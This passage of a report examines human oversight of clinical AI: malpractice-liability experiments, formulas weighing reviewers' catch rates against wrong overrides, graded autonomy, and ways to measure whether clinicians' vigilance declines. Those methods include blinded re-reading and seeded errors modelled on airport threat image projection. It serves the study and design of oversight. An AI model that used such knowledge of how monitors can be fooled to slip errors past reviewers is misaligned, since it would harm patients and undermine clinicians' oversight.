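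Software that meets all four criteria is also not subject to the FDA's rules for monitoring devices after sale. The law therefore relies heavily on independent review in products whose manufacturers do not have to tell the agency how well that review works.

### How blame can favour agreement

When a patient sues, the court has to decide whether the clinician acted with reasonable care. Few cases have involved medical AI so far, so researchers ask people to judge hypothetical ones.

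In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in a case about a brain scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (75%) found that she had failed in her duty of care. Of the 140 told that she had read it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same conclusion both times, 74 (53%) did. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the order in which she read the scan and saw the AI's result.

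According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the 53% was close to the figure in scenarios where the radiologist used no AI. Reading the scan first therefore seems to remove the extra blame for disagreeing with a correct AI. The study did not test cases where the AI also missed the bleed. Earlier research, also described by AJMC, found that people blamed a radiologist less for a wrong conclusion if the AI had reached the same one.

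Together, these findings give a clinician a legal reason to agree with the AI. Jurors may treat her harshly if she overrides a correct AI and may be more lenient if she follows a wrong one. If she correctly overrides a wrong AI, the patient avoids the injury and no case reaches a jury.

Suppose q is her estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Let A be the chance of losing in court if she wrongly agrees with it, and let R be the chance of losing if she wrongly rejects it. If both errors would cause equal harm, agreeing carries less legal risk when:

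q > A ÷ (A + R)

If A and R are equal, she should agree when the AI is more likely right than wrong, which is also best for the patient. But if A is 50% and R is 75%, the threshold for agreeing falls to 40%, so a physician who thought only about lawsuits would follow an AI she believed had a 45% chance of being right. The 50% is invented, and most clinicians presumably care more about the patient than this calculation assumes.

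Lawyers had worried that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following AI advice that departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

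Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

| Dose the patient received | AI's advice | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
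|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among American adults, agreeing with the AI added 0.42 points when the dose was the same, whether or not that dose was standard. Standard care added 0.29 points regardless of whether the physician had agreed with the AI. In this scenario, agreeing with the AI protected the physician slightly more than following standard practice did.

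The German results were less uniform. Agreement clearly improved ratings from German physicians when the dose was non-standard, but it clearly improved ratings from German adults only when the dose was standard. The differences were modest everywhere, and every average was on the reasonable side of the scale. All participants judged the same invented case, so the results might differ for another illness or in a real trial.

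These experiments measured how people judge physicians, not whether physicians change their behaviour to avoid blame. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest the influence on behaviour may be indirect, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. For example, if a hospital required written reasons for every override of the AI but none for agreement, a busy clinician could avoid the paperwork by agreeing.

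### What happens when physicians are told who is responsible

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested the effect of responsibility more directly. They randomly assigned 105 physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from the advice.

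Physicians in the control group, who were told nothing about responsibility, made correct final diagnoses 59.2% of the time. Those told they bore full responsibility were correct 59.6% of the time. Those told they shared it equally with the AI's developers were correct 49.6% of the time, though this drop could be due to chance. The shared-responsibility group's confidence also matched its accuracy much less well than the control group's did.

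The fourth group, which received reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed, scored 71.7%, 12.5 percentage points above the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). A reminder at the point of disagreement may therefore work better than a general statement that the physician is responsible. The standard disclaimer that the clinician makes the final decision resembles the full-responsibility statement, so it may also be less effective than a timed reminder.

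The trial offers only limited support for the idea that blame makes physicians agree with the AI. Physicians with full responsibility agreed with it no more often than the control group, though agreement was higher with shared responsibility and with reminders. But the participants faced no patient, lawsuit or employer, so a statement on a screen may have put much less pressure on them than real liability would.

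The higher score also does not show that reminders helped physicians catch the AI's errors. Liu and Wu report overall accuracy, without separating the cases GPT-5.2 got right from those it got wrong. If its advice was usually right, reminders could have raised the score by leading physicians to accept it. A reminder triggered by disagreement would also not appear when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. Liu and Wu acknowledge that users might start to ignore the reminders over time.

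The mock-juror study adds a legal reason for having the clinician record her own answer before she sees the AI's. But the record could hurt her in court if it showed that she had found the bleed and then changed her answer after seeing the AI's.

### Whether anyone has to measure vigilance

None of these rules expressly requires a hospital to measure, after deployment, how many of the AI's errors its overseers catch. ISO 14971 comes closest for manufacturers. If a manufacturer's risk analysis assumes that radiologists catch 90% of the bleeds the AI misses, evidence that they catch 60% should lead the manufacturer to revise the analysis and perhaps the device. But the standard does not prescribe a test of the radiologists, and the two machine-learning guides cannot require one.

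The AI Act will require providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, and hospitals to monitor how the systems operate. A provider could report its software's accuracy every year without measuring anyone's vigilance. High-risk systems will also have to keep automatic logs. If a hospital combined these logs with clinicians' final decisions, it could calculate how often clinicians override the AI, but not how often they are right to do so.

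The manufacturer has to keep the risk analysis up to date, but the hospital holds most of the information about what its clinicians do. When buying a device, a hospital could ask the manufacturer what share of errors it assumed clinicians would catch, and agree to share the results of local tests.

Fear of liability may discourage hospitals from running those tests. A hospital that records a catch rate of 60% and does nothing could look worse in court than one that never measured it. Regulators could reduce that disincentive by requiring the measurement for devices whose safety depends on a person catching their errors.

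## Choosing an autonomy level: what the cases show

Manufacturers, hospitals and, in Utah, a state government have chosen autonomy levels case by case. Neither the device standards nor the law sets a level for each medical task.

### Seven kinds of system compared

| System | Serious error, and whether anyone can undo it | Time to intervene | Overseer's independent evidence | How often the AI is wrong | Overseer | Autonomy level |
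|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Missed sepsis, which can be fatal | Hours | Strong: the patient | About six in seven flagged stays are false alarms | Nurses and doctors | Low |
| Diagnostic advice | Wrong treatment, often reversible after the next test | Minutes to days | Strong with a real patient | Unknown in routine use | Physicians | Low |
| Polyp detection | Missed growth, which a later examination may find | Seconds | Weak: the same video | Unknown, because misses stay hidden | Endoscopists, including trainees | Low |
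| Breast screening | Missed cancer, often with a worse prognosis when found | About a minute per examination | Weak: the same images, plus reported symptoms | About one detected cancer per 5,000 low-scoring examinations | Breast radiologists | Low for diagnosis, high for the number of readers |
| Eye screening and normal chest X-rays | Missed disease, which a later test may find | None before the result | None at the time | Serious misses in about 1 in 650 cleared X-rays at one hospital | Camera operators, and radiologists who audit | High |
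| Insulin pumps | Severe low glucose, treatable with sugar, though nobody can remove the insulin | Minutes to hours | Strong: symptoms, meals and finger-prick tests | Occasional sensor and infusion-set failures | Patients and parents | High between meals |
| Prescription renewals | A harmful drug continued, with possible lasting damage | Before dispensing now, afterwards in later phases | Weak: mostly the AI's own interview | Unknown, but physicians disagreed with 9% of recommended renewals | The company's physicians | Low, due to rise |

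The availability of a person explains the autonomy levels better than the severity of the errors does. An insulin pump adjusts doses without approval, even though an error can cause a seizure within hours, because nobody could approve a hundred doses a day, including at night. Polyp software only draws boxes around possible polyps, although its misses usually take years to do harm, because an endoscopist is in the room anyway. Dose limits also make the pump's autonomy safer by capping the damage from a single error.

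People with the least training oversee some of the most autonomous systems. This can be reasonable if they can do the tasks left to them. A camera operator with four hours of training can retake a blurred photograph but cannot check the software's diagnosis. Pump users have a harder job because they must take over dosing when the automation fails.

In most of these systems, people check the AI's warnings more carefully than its reassurances. A sepsis alert prompts someone to examine the patient, and a high-scoring mammogram gets two readers. A patient without an alert or a woman with a low score gets less attention, which makes errors of omission harder to catch. Utah's pilot would have the same weakness in its last phase, when physicians would review every case the AI escalated but only a sample of renewals.

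The overseers also differ in what they know that the AI does not. A more experienced physician reviewing Utah's renewals might add little, because she would mostly read the same AI interview. Phoning the patient would probably add more.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose an AI is wrong in a share e of cases and a person reviews every output. She corrects a share c of the errors (the catch rate). She also changes a share f of the correct outputs to something wrong (the wrong-override rate). The share of cases still wrong after review is:

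error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The e(1 − c) part is the errors she missed, and the (1 − e)f part is the errors she added. Without review, the error rate would be e, so review helps only if:

e·c > (1 − e)·f

With an error rate of 4% and a catch rate of 50%, 1,000 cases would turn out like this:

| | f = 1% | f = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 40 | 40 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 20 | 20 |
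| Errors the overseer adds | About 10 | About 29 |
| Errors after review | About 30 | About 49 |

Review helps at a wrong-override rate of 1% and does harm at 3%. The break-even point is about 2.1%.

The share of correct outputs an overseer can spoil before doing more harm than good falls as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the overseer catches half of its errors, the limit is about one in 200 correct outputs. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about one in 2,000. If a hospital updates its software and keeps the same reviewers, their oversight could therefore go from helpful to harmful even if they work as well as before.

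Catching more errors may not help either, if the overseer does it by trusting all of the AI's outputs less. Suppose a warning about automation bias raises the share of AI errors caught from 50% to 80%, but also raises the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden from 1% to 3%. The errors left in 1,000 cases would rise from about 30 to about 37.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If A is the average harm from an AI error that the overseer corrects and B is the average harm from an error she adds, review reduces harm when:

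e·c·A > (1 − e)·f·B

In the 3% example, review is worthwhile if A is more than about 1.4 times B. A radiologist who catches missed brain bleeds and sometimes orders an unnecessary repeat scan easily meets that condition, but one who dismisses real bleeds the AI flagged may not. The hospital also has to count the time review takes from other patients.

### How often clinicians override correct AI

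*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 clinicians at a South Korean hospital on 100 images of eardrums. The clinicians diagnosed the images without help and, three months later, with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI alone got the main diagnosis right for 95% of the images.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
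| 3 ear specialists (professors) | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Every group improved greatly with AI, but none matched the AI alone. Together, the clinicians made about 129 errors in 1,300 AI-assisted diagnoses, an error rate of 9.9%, compared with the AI's 5%. By the review formula, their wrong-override rate must have been between about 5% (if they caught none of the AI's errors) and about 10% (if they caught them all).

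In 499 cases, the AI's diagnosis differed from the clinician's original one. Clinicians rejected it in 104 of these cases and were right in only 33 of those 104. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of their disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents, and ended up less accurate than the residents.

The test favoured the AI. The images came from the hospital that had supplied the AI's training data, and the researchers had excluded any image on which two specialists disagreed. Clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image and could not examine the patient. If the test had used unclear images from another hospital, more of the rejections might have been right.

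Other studies found excessive overrides. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for signs of disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the AI. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 75% of studies of algorithmic advice found aversion to algorithms, and that the aversion is strongest among highly expert decision-makers.

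But experts' overrides can also usually be right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). On 86 occasions, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right on 76. A single radiologist would probably be right less often than such a majority. Still, an override rate means little unless the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong for those patients.

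Experience does not reliably predict who will override AI well. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the AI was right 86% of the time, and the most experienced physicians used it best. Medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Expertise may have helped more there than in the Korean study because the AI made more errors for experts to catch.

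Even good overseers may not make up for a less accurate AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI first reader with a human one. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it flagged more healthy women at the threshold the researchers had set.

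### Clinicians with AI against either alone

Studies that combine many experiments compare people using AI with people working alone and with AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, most of which used older kinds of AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

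Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on who was better at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a version on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

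Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint dated 26 October 2026. They pooled 420 papers from all fields and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (a shortfall of 0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that this division caused the improvement. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. The shortfall estimate comes from just 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, and it may be slightly exaggerated because picking the better of two scores after a test favours the luckier one.

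The evidence from medicine is similar. An analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher than clinicians alone, according to the physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. Fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that teams in that analysis did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other. This is some evidence against making clinicians answer before they see the AI's output, though average scores can hide over-reliance.

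*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance, rather than for more trust in general.

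Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and only one followed decisions over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task rather than patients' outcomes. The pooled results still give good reason to offer clinicians AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether clinicians should review everything an accurate AI does. They can't show how well clinicians would catch errors after a year of routine use.

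### Three positions on who should decide

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians should keep the authority to decide. AI can help identify what is wrong and what treatments exist, but someone still has to decide what should be done for a particular patient and answer to the patient for that choice. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that chemotherapy would give a patient three more months. Whether she should have it still depends on how she wants to spend that time, which an accuracy study cannot determine. The paper calls for a ban on forced automation, openness with patients about AI, and outputs that clinicians can trace and explain.

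They accept that a clinician who refuses, without a good reason, to use a tool proven to reduce errors is failing in her duty. Their argument is strongest for choices that depend on a patient's values and weaker for factual questions, such as whether a photograph shows retinopathy. A clinician's authority also does little good if she does not examine the decision. They cite research on "false confirmation", in which an AI agrees with a clinician's mistaken first judgement and she accepts the agreement uncritically. Researchers estimated that this happens in 5–30% of decisions.

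The strongest argument for letting AI act alone in narrow, validated tasks follows from the review formula. If the AI is rarely wrong and reviewers change too many correct answers to wrong ones, review harms patients and wastes time. Hardian Health also argues that manufacturers use the clinician's check to shift risk from the product to its user. Manufacturers often don't make clear whether the clinician should rely on the output or assess the case afresh. Hardian wants them to gather stronger evidence and then state that clinicians can rely on the device.

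High scores on broad tests do not meet that standard. The Hindustan Times piece reports that a system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. But MIRA still got about 38 cases wrong, and we can't tell from simulated records what would have happened to those patients. The argument for autonomy is much stronger when a hospital has measured the AI's errors on its own patients and would notice if those errors increased.

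Graded autonomy lets the AI handle some cases alone and pass others to people, and the AI's share of cases rises or falls as evidence accumulates. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a program that is 52% sure a bone marrow cell is a plasma cell, which matters for diagnosing a blood cancer. The program could send the cell to an expert instead of reporting "plasma cell".

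Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed a similar division for X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases it is confident about, while clinicians would read the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure themselves. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, an AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Uncertain AI advice made them perform worse.

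Breast screening offers several intermediate levels of autonomy. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that AI could replace the second reader without an unacceptable loss of accuracy when people settled its disagreements with the first reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* combined an extra AI check of mammograms with a simulation in which AI cleared low-risk ones. The combination would have found 10.4% more cancers with 19–31% fewer human readings. However, the increase came from only 11 cancers, and AI did not clear anyone in practice.

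With graded autonomy, a wrong choice of level affects fewer patients, and the hospital can reverse the choice provided it still has people with the time and skill to do the work. Graded autonomy seems the best default for image reading. Decisions that depend on a patient's values should stay with her and her clinician, however accurate the AI becomes.

### Whether picking out easy cases is a clinical judgement

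A critic could object that graded autonomy gives the AI a judgement meant for clinicians. An X-ray is easy only if it contains no subtle but important abnormality, and checking for one is the radiologist's job.

The objection is strong in individual cases, because an AI can be confident and wrong about an unusual patient. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI is reliable only for common presentations. Their example is software trained on patients of mixed ages that can fail badly on children's wrists because growing bones look different. Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the AI's confidence is not enough to identify an easy case.

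Clinicians can set a rule in advance for sorting a whole group of patients into easy and hard cases, then test whether it works. Suppose an AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and labels 600 of the cases easy. If 24 of the errors are among those 600, the sorting is useless, because the error rate is 4% in both groups. If only three are, the error rate is 0.5% among the easy cases and about 9% among the rest. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, readers found far fewer cancers in low-scoring examinations than in high-scoring ones. This is encouraging, but the readers knew the scores and may have missed some cancers.

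So the sorting involves clinical judgement, but a clinician need not repeat that judgement for every patient. Clinicians should decide how many misses are acceptable and which patients the AI must not handle alone, such as children or people with new symptoms. Separate software can also flag patients who differ greatly from those in the training data, as Toma and Yusupov suggest.

Automating the easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, a problem Bainbridge described. A hospital could put a random share of the easy cases back into the ordinary worklist without labelling them. Clinicians would keep seeing normal results and the hospital would get an audit sample, but it would lose some of the time saved. How many cases this would take is unknown.

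### A procedure for choosing the level and lowering it

A hospital could choose an autonomy level in seven steps, illustrated here with software that checks head scans for bleeding. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Define the task and context of use. Moving an urgent scan up the queue is a different decision from releasing a report, so the two can have different autonomy levels.
2. List the possible errors. For each one, note how severe the harm is, how soon it becomes irreversible, and who could notice the error from what evidence. A missed bleed can cause brain damage within hours, so the software should wait for approval before it releases a report, or only change the reading order.
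3. Run the software silently on local patients. Compare the AI alone, staff alone and staff with AI on the same cases, and estimate the error, catch and wrong-override rates for each type of error.
4. Apply the review formula, weighted by harm. Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans. Specialists correct 16 of those errors and add five, leaving nine. Trainees on the night shift correct eight and add 15, leaving 27. By number of errors, specialist review helps and trainee review does harm.
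5. Match the level to the least trained person who will be on duty. The hospital does not have to let the software work alone at night. It could let a trainee report a bleed that the AI missed, but require a specialist's agreement before she dismisses one that the AI flagged. This would prevent some of the most dangerous wrong overrides, at the cost of more calls to specialists. The hospital should also check that staff can do the task without the software.
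6. Raise the level gradually. Start with one group of patients, set the required results in advance, and keep enough staff in practice to return to the previous level.
7. Agree on when to lower the level, and give someone on every shift the authority to do it.

The hospital should lower the AI's autonomy level after a major software update, a change of scanner or the addition of a new patient group, until another silent run shows that the results still hold. It should also lower the level if the share of scans the AI clears changes without explanation, if the catch rate falls below the rate the hospital assumed, or if a serious miss reveals a kind of error that nobody had considered. If the usual level depends on a qualified overseer, the hospital should use a lower one on shifts without that person.

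Lowering the AI's autonomy level should change more than the number of outputs someone has to approve. If radiologists have stopped checking the software's reports, requiring them to sign every one would restore a check that has already failed. It would be better for them to read the scans before seeing the AI's answer, or for the hospital to switch the software off for the patients it handles badly.

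## Measuring whether vigilance drops after deployment

A hospital may choose an autonomy level on the assumption that its staff will catch 80% of the AI's errors. A year later, it needs to know whether they still do. Most systems record how often clinicians change the AI's output, so this override rate is easy to track, but it can fall either because the AI makes fewer errors or because clinicians catch fewer of them.

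### Why the override rate misleads

If e is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the wrong-override rate, then:

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

The first part counts helpful overrides and the second harmful ones. The table gives three situations for 1,000 cases.

| | At launch | Vigilance halves | The AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Catch rate (c) | 80% | 40% | 80% |
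| Wrong-override rate (f) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides | 59 | 39 | 39 |
| AI errors that get through | 10 | 30 | 5 |

The hospital sees overrides fall from 59 to 39 in both later situations, but compared with launch, the number of errors that get through triples in one and halves in the other.

Vigilance can also drop while the override rate stays steady. If the catch rate fell to 40% and the wrong-override rate rose to about 4%, the overall override rate would stay at 5.9%. To measure the catch rate, the hospital needs cases in which it knows the AI was wrong.

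### Errors in drafted notes and messages

AI scribes are a useful setting for measuring whether vigilance drops because clinicians sign so many of the drafts these tools produce. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. Similar tools draft replies to patients' messages.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe with 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. Nineteen of the rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One of these added an instruction to start aspirin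 for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned.

Suppose 20 clinicians each sign 15 notes a day, or about 18,000 a quarter. At the Davis rate, about 950 of the drafts would contain a serious error. If the clinicians caught 90% of these, about 95 would end up in patients' records. If they caught 80%, about 190 would.

*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) explains why clinicians may miss errors in notes drafted by AI scribes. Clinicians usually check the draft after the patient has left and must remember what was said, sometimes after several similar consultations. Most drafts look good enough, and hospitals buy scribes to save time, so careful checking can feel like an obstacle. Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no incorrect text on the screen to spot.

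Checking still removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's errors may be harder to catch than speech-recognition errors, which often stand out because the misheard word makes no sense in its sentence.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on drafted replies to 1,570 messages. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians evidently avoided many of the worse drafts, but they still used some in which the checker found errors. They may have corrected some of those errors before sending, and the checker was presumably wrong in some cases.

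### Time spent and edits made

The software collects editing data automatically, at almost no cost. These data can show a sudden change in behaviour, such as a clinician who stops editing altogether.

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) used such data from 1,295 clinicians in Sweden over 18 months. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds in clinicians' first two months with the scribe and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes left unedited fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. Some of the researchers, but not the statistician, were affiliated with the scribe's maker.

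These figures show no sign of growing carelessness, but they are weak evidence of vigilance. The software measured editing time from the first edit to the last. A clinician who read a draft closely for two minutes and then corrected one word would have an editing time near zero, while one who took a ten-minute phone call between two corrections would have an editing time of more than ten minutes. The researchers also could not tell whether clinicians had accepted the unedited notes, corrected them later in the medical record or thrown them away.

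Editing time also depends on the type of consultation and the device. It was 55% shorter after telephone consultations than after in-person visits, and about twice as long on mobile devices as on desktop computers. A clinic that moved many consultations to the telephone would see editing time fall even if everyone checked as carefully as before, so it should compare telephone notes with earlier telephone notes.

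Researchers often use edit distance, which counts the words or characters that differ between the draft and the final text. A small distance can mean that the draft was good or that nobody checked it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes how poor drafts of patient messages can either add to clinicians' workload or reach patients unedited.

Many edits don't correct errors. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly shortened and reorganised drafts, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes the same pattern. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised an experimental system that interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes. The physicians saw a clinically significant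 reason to edit in 40% of instances, but independent evaluators who compared edited and unedited notes found no significant improvement in the quality of care.

Physicians may also leave a draft unedited because it needs no changes. In the Davis pilot, they left 14.9% of drafts unedited and had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. *Editing with AI* (2025) reports a more worrying result. Doctors edited only 34 of 144 AI-written answers to patients' questions, and one explained, "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong." Editing time would not reveal that she had read the answer and accepted a lower standard.

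Clinicians also differ too much for a common target to make sense. At Davis, physicians' averages for the share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring trends in the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes as an early sign that vigilance has changed. This seems reasonable if reviewers compare each clinician's results with her own earlier ones, and if they respond to a change by examining the notes more closely rather than drawing a conclusion about the clinician.

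Counting additions and deletions separately may also help, because additions can fix omissions and deletions can remove false statements. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none. If a scribe often invents information and clinicians almost never delete anything, the hospital should find out why.

### Blinded re-reading of random cases

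In blinded re-reading, a second clinician assesses a randomly chosen case without knowing what the first decided. For an AI scribe, the second clinician listens to a recording of the consultation and lists the errors in its draft, without seeing the signed note. A colleague then checks which of those errors remain in the signed note.

catch rate = draft errors that the signed note corrects ÷ all errors in the draft

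The comparison also shows where the first clinician changed a correct statement to a wrong one, so it can estimate the wrong-override rate. Its main advantage is that it uses the AI's real errors in ordinary work.

Re-reading drafts takes a lot of time, though. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a hospital would have to re-read about 3,800 to find 200 with one. At 15 minutes each, that is more than 900 hours. Including minor errors would cut this to about 160 hours, because about a third of the Davis drafts had at least one error, serious or minor, and re-reading 625 drafts would then be enough to find 200 with errors. But a clinician who ignores a trivial error may still catch a dangerous one, so the hospital should report the catch rates for serious and minor errors separately.

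A hospital may also have no recordings to listen to. The Swedish scribe does not store audio to protect patients' privacy, so a hospital with a similar system would have to ask a random sample of patients for permission to record.

Having clinicians audit their own notes takes less time. At Davis, entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, although most physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also audited a random selection of their own notes. Self-audits are useful for learning what kinds of error a scribe makes, but they are a poor test of vigilance because a clinician who overlooked an omission when signing a note may overlook it again.

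### Seeded cases and the airport example

A seeded case avoids the long search for natural errors because the hospital plants an error and knows the answer. Airports have used this method for years through threat image projection (TIP) software, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. The security officer presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately tells her whether the threat was fictional. Her hit rate, which is the same idea as a catch rate, is the share of these fictional threats she detects. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

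In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found a hit rate of 88% for projected threats at one European airport. They then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. The officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. An officer who learned to recognise the flaws could have a high hit rate without being good at finding real weapons.

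Seeding may also improve the vigilance it measures. In an experiment described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. This is a good reason to seed cases, but the catch rate might drop if a hospital stopped seeding them.

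The medical evidence comes from short experiments such as the Lahore trial. No published trial appears to have deliberately inserted errors into clinicians' routine work and tracked for months what share they caught.

A hospital needs enough seeded cases in each period to tell a real fall from chance. The sample-size formula for the proposed colonoscopy trial also works here. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a catch rate of 90%, it gives these numbers:

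| Catch rate falls from 90% to | Seeded cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 85% | About 680 |
| 80% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 60 |
| 60% | About 30 |

For the group of 20 clinicians, 200 seeded cases a quarter would be about 1% of their notes, or ten cases per clinician.

Patient messages are the easiest place to start. A fictional patient could write that she missed a dose of her blood thinner, and the draft reply could contain a planted error telling her to double the next one. If the clinician tried to send it, the software would block it and point out the error. A fictional patient would not work for consultation notes, because the clinician would know they had never met, so the error would have to be planted in the draft note for a real consultation, which carries more risk.

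Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to check this for software security that could be adapted to medicine:

ratio = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means that clinicians miss the scribe's own errors and seeded errors equally often. If re-reading showed that they missed 25% of the scribe's own errors but only 10% of the seeded ones, the ratio would be 2.5, and the seeded catch rate of 90% would overstate the real one, 75%. Reusing errors that the scribe made in earlier drafts should bring the ratio closer to 1. Even if the ratio stays higher, the hospital can still use seeded cases to track changes in vigilance, as long as it keeps their difficulty constant.

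### Sessions without the AI

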